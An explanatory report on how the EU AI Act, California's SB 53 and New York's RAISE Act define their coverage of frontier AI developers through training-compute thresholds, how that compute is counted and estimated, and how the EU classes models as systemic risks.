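# Which AI developers the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover

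## The three laws and the numbers that set their scope

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties on companies that build the most advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The EU AI Act is a regulation that applies across the European Union. SB 53 (formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) are state laws. All three address very large-scale harm, such as the harm a model could cause by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

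Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York wanted to cover the few leading AI developers and leave most others alone. All three laws set their scope mainly by the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York, where the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

### Operations, FLOP and training compute

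A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer runs a batch of data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next batch. All of this is done with additions and multiplications. Each one performed on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which measures speed rather than total work.

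The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, has a peak rate of about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, ten thousand of these chips would perform 10^25 operations in just under twelve days and 10^26 in 116 days. Real clusters run well below their peak rate, so both totals would take longer to reach, but 10^26 would still take ten times as long as 10^25. The European Commission, in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, estimated that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. On the same hardware, ten times as many operations would cost roughly ten times as much.

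So a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls between the EU and state thresholds. The EU presumes that it is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk ("systemic-risk model" for short), the class with the heaviest duties. Under the two state laws, it is not a "frontier model", so its developer has no duties for it.

### Where the two numbers came from

The American threshold is about six weeks older than the European one. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". (Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers.) Few people thought any model then in use had reached that figure, so the requirement was aimed at the next generation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

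The number stayed in use after the order ended. State Senator Scott Wiener had already put it into SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and he used it again in SB 53. The definition of a frontier model in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) repeats the order's phrase about integer or floating-point operations, and New York's definition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, uses the same words as California's.

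The EU set its number in the last weeks of negotiations over the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added one, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing on the act's timeline. In the autumn of 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models. The compromise of 9 December 2023 put light duties on all of them and reserved heavy duties for the most powerful. To identify those models, the negotiators chose a threshold of 10^25, which the Commission expected at the time to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

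The EU set its threshold just below the leading models of 2023, while Washington set its threshold above them, which explains much of the tenfold gap. Neither figure came from a finding that models become dangerous at a particular amount of computation. In a recital reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the EU's lawmakers called theirs an initial threshold and wanted it to change as algorithms and hardware improved. It was still 10^25 in the act's text as of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission gives in *Article 51*.

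### Who passed the laws, and when they began

The European Parliament and the Council passed the AI Act, and the EU published it on 12 July 2024. Its parts start on different dates. The chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For the first year, companies had binding duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. Its AI Office, which supervises the providers of these models, instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

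The Digital Omnibus on AI, dated 8 July 2026 in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the EU AI Act. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose AI models, so news that the EU has "delayed the AI Act" can be misleading.

California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September. The act sets no start date for these duties. Under California's default rule, an ordinary statute takes effect on the following 1 January, so SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) also gives January 2026 as the start date.

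New York's dates are more complicated, and some trackers get them wrong. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out this sequence and gives 1 January 2027 as the start date. The statute itself, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives the same date for the whole article, "Effective January 1, 2027".

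The March 2026 date in some trackers probably comes from the first version of the RAISE Act. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) still carries a section from that version marked "Effective March 19, 2026", ninety days after the governor signed it. The amendment replaced that date. As of early December 2026, the RAISE Act is law but its duties have not taken effect.

New York is nevertheless preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its Department of Financial Services opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

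Congress had passed no law displacing either state act by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expected the differing state laws to survive the November midterm elections and saw a federal standard as only a possibility. There is also no sign that a court had blocked either act. New York was still registering companies in November, and SB 53 had been in effect for most of a year.

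That could change, because SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it (overrides state law on the same subject). A bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Its sponsors named the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those affected. The draft would also have put similar federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

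### What crossing a threshold brings

In the EU, some duties begin far below 10^25 operations of training compute, and heavier ones apply above that threshold. In California and New York, a developer below 10^26 operations has no duties under these acts. Above that threshold, revenue determines whether a developer has light or heavy duties.

The EU's lighter duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the Commission, a provider must document how it built and tested the model, inform the businesses that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

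The provider of a systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, which can happen well before training ends. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. The definition of systemic risk in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely from the most capable models.

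The state laws focus on a narrower idea, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

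Anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer" and has a short list of duties. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only give a contact channel, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Only California adds protection for whistleblowers, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

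A "large frontier developer", one over the revenue line, has to do considerably more:

- It must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The New York version, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), covers the same ten topics as California's, including the risks of models that a company uses only in-house.
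- Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part.
- It must send the state regular summaries of its assessments of in-house use, normally every three months.
- In New York it must also register. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and that it must pay a share of the oversight office's costs.

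The state laws mostly require disclosure. A large frontier developer sets its own risk thresholds and must then follow what it has published, and Gluck notes that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. The EU goes further. It requires providers to reduce the risks they find, and the AI Office can intervene if they don't. In California, SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skips its transparency report breaks the law but can't be fined under the act.

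| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same as SB 53 |
| Effect of passing it | Presumption that the model is a systemic-risk model | The model is a frontier model | Same as SB 53 |
| Other ways in | High-impact capabilities shown by other evidence, or designation by the Commission | None | None |
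| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | More than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included | Same as SB 53 |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

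## How training compute is counted

All three laws compare a total amount of training compute with a threshold, so developers have to know what counts towards that total. Developers first pre-train a leading model on an enormous body of text and other data. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They may also generate artificial training data, test the model, and run experiments that fail. The European Commission has published detailed guidance on which of these activities count. The California and New York laws each address this in one sentence, with identical wording.

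### What the EU counts

The AI Act refers only to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". A recital, in the explanatory text at the front of the act, adds that this covers work meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail. They don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 seems not to have changed how compute is counted, since none of the main changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concerns it.

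As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes any computation that directly updates the parameters, whether in pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also includes the computation used to generate synthetic data (training data that a model has written), unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded synthetic data counts too. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the provider must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. A provider that merges existing models or starts from existing weights must also add the computation that produced those weights.

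Providers may leave out:

- the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, which can be impossible to tell apart from other public data
- tests that only measure the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- exploratory research and failed experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learned from them
- the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one
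- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts during reinforcement learning
- the repetition of intermediate calculations to save memory.

This approach resembles the advice of outside experts who studied the question for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended counting computation by default, with specific exclusions. They also warned that the act's word "cumulative" is hard to apply, because training methods keep changing and developers update their models so often that it is difficult to say where one model ends and the next begins.

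### When a provider keeps training its own model

The Commission accounts for frequent updates by defining a model broadly. It counts the large pre-training run and everything the provider later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, before or after release, as part of the same model. A provider therefore can't restart the compute count by giving an updated version a new name.

If a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and later adds 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the EU presumption applies, even though the model was below the threshold at release. The Commission therefore tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use.

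The Commission clearly reads the act as counting training done after deployment. A provider might object that the recital mentions only work done "prior to deployment", and the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

It is also unclear whether a small model distilled from the same provider's large one counts as a separate model. The Commission gives distillation as one reason for interpreting "model" broadly, which suggests that the small model might be a stage in the large model's lifecycle. But the Commission also lets the provider exclude the large model's training compute from the small model's total, which makes sense only if the small model has its own total. Treating them as separate models seems more natural, since their weights differ. Different rules apply when another company does the further training.

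### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. The Commission describes two common estimation methods.

The hardware-based method works from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. Assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed, the Commission estimates that training took about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

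The architecture-based method works from the model. It multiplies the number of passes the training data makes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. For large language models of the usual design, there is a well-known shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up the training data. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as much work, adding four operations. The shortcut ignores some work that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, so it gives too low a figure when that text is very long.

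### One model, two thresholds

Take a model with 4 × 10^11 (400 billion) active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 (15 trillion) training tokens. The word "active" is there because many large models send each token through only part of the network. The Commission offers its shortcut for "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. For other models, the parameters that sit idle do no arithmetic, so the same reasoning gives a formula with only the active ones:

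6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The developer could reach the same figure from its hardware records. Suppose it used 30,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, for 3 million seconds (just under 35 days), and the chips averaged 40% of their peak:

30,000 × 3,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10^25

Real figures will rarely match this closely, because hardware records can include repeated calculations, or work that the developer lost in a crash and had to redo. The parameter formula covers only the training needed in principle.

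At 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the model is well above the EU threshold of 10^25 but only a little over a third of the state threshold of 10^26. An error of 30% would not change either result, since the true total would still be between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25.

If the developer spends a further 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model under both state laws. The uncertainty now matters because the estimate is only 6% above the state threshold. With a 30% error, the true total could be as low as 7.4 × 10^25. Neither state act sets a permitted margin of error, so a developer this close to the threshold can't be sure whether its model exceeds it.

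The same arithmetic applies to distillation under the EU rules. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model to generate 10^13 tokens of private data, then trains a small model with 10^10 parameters on them. Training the small model takes about 6 × 10^23 operations. Generating the data requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, but takes 8 × 10^24 operations because the larger model has 40 times as many parameters. The small model's total is 8.6 × 10^24, nearly all of it from generating the data. This is just below the EU threshold because the larger model's own training doesn't count.

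### What California and New York count

Under both state acts, the total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology's official summary of the state's definitions, contains this sentence, as does the New York State Senate's published text of the RAISE Act. The reinforcement learning in the example therefore counts in both states, as it does in the EU. But the sentence lists only what a developer must include, not what it may exclude, and it leaves several ordinary situations unclear.

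Synthetic data is probably the most important of these. If a developer uses an older model to write training data before the new model's training begins, that work doesn't look like part of the "original training run". But the threshold applies to the computing power used to train the model, which arguably includes making the training data.

A similar question arises within reinforcement learning, where the model generates attempts and then learns from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer in the example trained once on everything the model generated, generation accounted for a quarter of the 7 × 10^25 operations. Excluding generation would reduce the model's total to about 8.9 × 10^25, and it would no longer be a frontier model. The natural reading is that computing "for" reinforcement learning includes both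 steps, but a developer with a total near 10^26 has a reason to argue that generation doesn't count.

It is also uncertain whether failed runs count. The acts refer to the original training run in the singular, which suggests that a developer needn't count a run it abandoned completely. If the developer continued training from the abandoned run's weights, the case for counting that run is much stronger, because its compute contributed to the finished model. The Commission's guidelines set out the same results explicitly.

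The state acts count integer (whole-number) operations as well as floating-point ones, while the Commission's counting rules do not mention integer arithmetic. A developer therefore could not avoid the state acts by training a model with integers. Read literally, the state wording would also cover the integer arithmetic that computers use for routine tasks such as tracking memory addresses. Neither of the standard estimation methods includes those operations, and it seems unlikely that lawmakers meant to count them.

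The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The 2026 amendment removed that rule, so a distilled model is now covered only if its own total compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

New York's oversight office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, and could use that power to define which training compute counts. SB 53 grants no similar general power, though California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. For now, a developer could reasonably use the Commission's method for its state calculations, but neither state has to accept the result.

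### When the developer has to know the total

A provider in the EU has to make its first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. According to the act, the provider can know early whether the model will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning and computing power has to be set aside in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 3.6 × 10^25, and explains how the provider arrived at it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to monitor the total and notify the Commission if the total becomes reasonably likely to cross it.

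Erben and colleagues had also proposed that notification happen when a company commits resources to pre-training. They thought the rules needed to be clearer about how certain a provider has to be. The phrase "reasonably likely" still leaves room for judgement.

Under the state acts, a developer that has only begun training is already a frontier developer if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If the developer in the example planned its reinforcement learning from the outset, it was a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training, when the total was close to zero. It became one later if it decided on the extra training only after pre-training had ended.

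Neither state requires a special notice when a developer crosses 10^26. But in practice, a large developer in New York will have to work out its total early to register before developing the model.

### Who checks the figure

All three laws rely on developers to calculate their own training compute. In the EU, the Commission at least receives a figure and an explanation from any provider that notifies it. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it seems to prefer discussion. The AI Office expects its technical dialogues with companies to continue and intensify after August 2026, and it expects to use its formal powers when those talks are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

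California and New York may never receive a developer's training compute figure. Developers' mandatory transparency reports don't have to include it. New York's disclosure statement must cover the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, although the state office may ask for more. A developer that decides it is below 10^26 operations has nothing to file, so an official who suspects a mistake would have to start from other evidence.

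Outsiders can apply the formulas only if they know the number of parameters and tokens, or the chips used and the running time, and companies often keep these secret. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that China's DeepSeek was the only company with a new reasoning model that had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. They suggested comparing the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates to check a declared figure, and protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters to find undeclared training runs.

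Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the EU act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none had an independent technical way to check the figures companies report. Cloud companies' billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long, but they miss training in a developer's own data centres, and no single company's records cover a run split among several providers. Chips that securely count their own operations would be more reliable. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide enough use.

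## How a model comes to be classed as a systemic risk in the EU

The EU's heaviest duties apply to models classed as systemic risks, which are usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider whose model is above that threshold can argue that it doesn't belong in this class, and the Commission can add a model that is below it.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is classed as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. *Article 52* sets out the procedure for both routes. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, along with Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation. It also restated the Commission's power to revise the threshold and the annex.

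### Only general-purpose models count

Both routes apply only to general-purpose AI models. The act defines these by the range of tasks they can perform and sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt. That number of operations is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

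A model that can competently do a wide range of tasks is general-purpose even if it was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations. Models trained with more than that are outside the definition if they lack this ability, and the Commission's examples include models trained with 10^24 operations to play chess, model the weather or sharpen images. A model that only transcribes speech is also outside the definition, even though it generates text.

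### What "high-impact capabilities" means

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission expects this level to rise as models improve, so a model could meet the definition when it is released and no longer meet it two years later.

The definition doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a model has to match them at everything or only at something dangerous, such as finding software flaws. Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can specify these in a delegated act, which is secondary law adopted under powers the AI Act gives it, but it does not appear to have done so.

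Without official benchmarks, models are classed as systemic risks mainly through the presumption based on training compute. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes training compute as only one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do. It adds that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

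A provider has to estimate its training compute before the large pre-training run, so the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission will often fall before there is a model to test.

Article 52 allows a provider to argue "with its notification" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. A provider that notifies on time may have to make this argument about a model it hasn't trained yet, so the Commission accepts forecasts. It asks for benchmark results, either achieved or predicted from scaling analyses, in which a developer studies how performance improves with size and compute and then extrapolates. It also strongly advises providers to include anything else that bears on the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, its number of parameters, how they selected the training data, and which tools they expect it to use.

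The more promising argument is that the model won't be among the most advanced. The Commission will compare its expected or actual capabilities with those of the leading models at the time of notification. It will also consider how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so this argument should be easier to make for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations than for one with similar scores trained with 9 × 10^25.

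A provider can also argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. It is hard to see what argument would succeed, because the Commission rejects any based on existing or planned safeguards, and the guidelines give no example of a characteristic that would be enough. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Safeguards can help meet those duties but can't remove them.

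The provider bears the burden of proof. To overturn the presumption, it needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption", and the Commission doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond, and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps.

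The provider must comply while the Commission considers its arguments, because its duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, not retroactively. A provider that delayed its risk assessment while waiting would have broken the law even if the Commission later accepted its arguments. The only general extension is for older models. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

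Even after acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the same model later, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

Article 52 mentions rebuttal only as part of the notification, and its reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated. This leaves no clear procedure for a provider that expects a strong model, notifies the Commission without arguing against the classification, and discovers a year later that the model is mediocre. The provider could presumably write to the AI Office anyway, but the guidelines don't describe how to submit late arguments. The same problem affects a model that was among the best at release and has since fallen far behind.

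### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model for two reasons, and they have different consequences.

If a provider should have notified the Commission about a model and didn't, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities, not from the date the Commission decides to class it as a systemic risk. The Commission can also fine the provider for failing to notify it.

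The other is that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. The provider has done nothing wrong, and its duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. For this kind of designation, the Commission has to take account of the criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters
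- the quality or size of the training data, measured in tokens, for example
- the training compute, or other signs of it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including specialised ones such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use
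- whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the act presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU
- the number of registered end-users.

The recital describes the decision as an overall assessment of these criteria. The annex doesn't weight them or require a model to meet all of them. The Commission can amend the list by delegated act.

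Of the seven criteria in the annex, only market reach has a numerical threshold. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Meeting this threshold does not by itself class the model as a systemic risk or require the provider to notify anyone. The annex doesn't define "registered business user" or specify whether "made available" means that the businesses use the model or only that they could.

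Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether reach alone is enough for designation. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the leading models, and the recital treats significant reach as an alternative to high capability. Read that way, the act would let the Commission designate a mediocre model that half of Europe's businesses depend on. But the act also defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model doesn't have, so the provider would have a serious argument against designation at the Court of Justice. The Commission would have a stronger case if it used reach as evidence of the model's capabilities.

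The Commission's Joint Research Centre assembled a pool of outside experts to work out how to categorise models, and JRC (2025) describes their six reports. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), one of the six, is entirely about reach.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the act's scientific panel. It appoints the panel's 60 independent experts, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, according to the European Commission.

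*Article 90*, in the European Commission's text, lets the panel send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The article also requires the alert to give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the provider. A 2025 implementing regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to support the alert. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes, however many members take part.

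After an alert, the Commission may use its investigative powers once it has informed the board of member-state representatives, but it does not have to designate the model. Article 52 links designation only to alerts about a concrete risk, not to alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51. This probably makes little difference, because the Commission can act on its own initiative after receiving either kind of alert.

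The panel will probably be most useful as a source of information. A provider below the compute threshold has no reason to tell the Commission about its model's capabilities, so someone else has to notice that the model is unusually good. The panel includes people who test models for a living. But requiring 31 votes may make alerts slow, especially given that a new model can lose its place among the best within months.

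### Reassessment after six months

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation based on Annex XIII, but not until six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. A provider that thinks the decision was wrong from the start would therefore have to challenge it in the EU's courts.

Under Article 52, the Commission must take the request into account, but reassessment is optional (it "may decide to reassess"). If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

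The most obvious new reason would be that other models have improved. High-impact capabilities are judged relative to the leading models, so a designated model that its provider leaves unchanged will eventually fall behind. A drop in the number of business users could also help the provider's case if the Commission had relied on the model's reach. The provider's duties continue while it waits.

### Three invented models

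Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 2 × 10^25 operations, spread evenly over 100 days. The company knows from this plan that the model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations, so it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate, probably before training begins. The duties for systemic-risk models apply from day 50, when the total passes 10^25.

The finished model is well behind the best models. If the company predicted this and argued it in the notification, it has a good case, because it can now add real benchmark results to its forecasts and its compute is only twice the threshold. Suppose the Commission accepts the arguments on day 200. The company has then had the full duties for 150 days and is free of them from that day on. If it later improves the model with a large amount of reinforcement learning, it may have to notify again, because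 the Commission treats the improved version as the same model and the facts behind its decision have changed.

If the company had hoped for a leading model and made no argument at the outset, it is in the gap described above, with a weak model, heavy duties and no clear procedure for having those duties lifted. A company that is unsure how its model will turn out would be wise to state its doubts in the notification, with a range of forecasts, even if the Commission is unlikely to accept them before seeing results.

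The presumption does not apply to a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, 60% of the threshold, even if it matches the best models on every major benchmark. A provider might reach that performance through better algorithms, or by distilling a much larger model whose own training compute doesn't count toward the threshold.

A model that the presumption doesn't cover may still be a systemic-risk model, because Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities and the presumption is only one way of establishing them. Under the Commission's guidelines, the classification and the duties apply as soon as a model has such capabilities. Taken literally, this means that the provider already has the full duties, without any decision by the Commission, and has to judge for itself whether its model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

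It is less clear whether the provider must also notify the Commission. Article 52 requires notification of any model that meets the condition of having high-impact capabilities, as this one does. But under the guidelines, until a delegated act adds benchmarks, only crossing the compute threshold or making certain large modifications to a model that already has high-impact capabilities triggers the duty to notify. The provider can reasonably rely on the guidelines, since only the Commission enforces these rules, but the Court of Justice could still read the article literally.

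The Commission would probably designate the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert. It would rely mainly on the benchmark results, but also on the model's autonomy, its tools and the number of businesses using it. The modest training compute would count against designation but wouldn't prevent it. If the Commission informed the provider on 1 February 2027, the duties would clearly apply from that date, and the provider could ask for a reassessment from 1 August. The release of newer models by then might well be a good reason to ask.

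Suppose a company trains a weather model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It forecasts storms better than any other system but can do nothing else. The model exceeds the 10^25 threshold, but the presumption of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose AI models, and this isn't one. The company therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission or rebut the presumption. The Commission can't designate the model either, however many businesses rely on its forecasts. The same is true of a model that only designs proteins, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences.

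A speech-transcription model of the same size is harder to classify. It generates text, so it meets the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models and can be excluded only under the exception for narrow models. The Commission's example of such a transcription model was trained with 10^24 operations. The Commission's reasoning doesn't depend on that amount, but a transcription model trained with thirty times as much compute could plausibly have gained other abilities, such as translating or answering questions.

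The provider itself decides whether the model is narrow, and has nothing to file if it concludes that it is. If the AI Office later disagrees, the model counts as a systemic-risk model from the date it crossed the threshold, and the provider has missed its deadline to notify. Providers therefore have good reason to test such a model for unintended abilities. A provider in real doubt could also notify the Commission and explain why it thinks the rules don't apply.

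### What the Commission had done by December 2026

There is no sign that the Commission had accepted a rebuttal, designated a model under the AI Act or published a list of systemic-risk models by early December 2026. Its press release of 30 July, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes the AI Office's new powers and its tools for complaints and whistleblowers, but names no systemic-risk model. The AI Office has since begun using those powers, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

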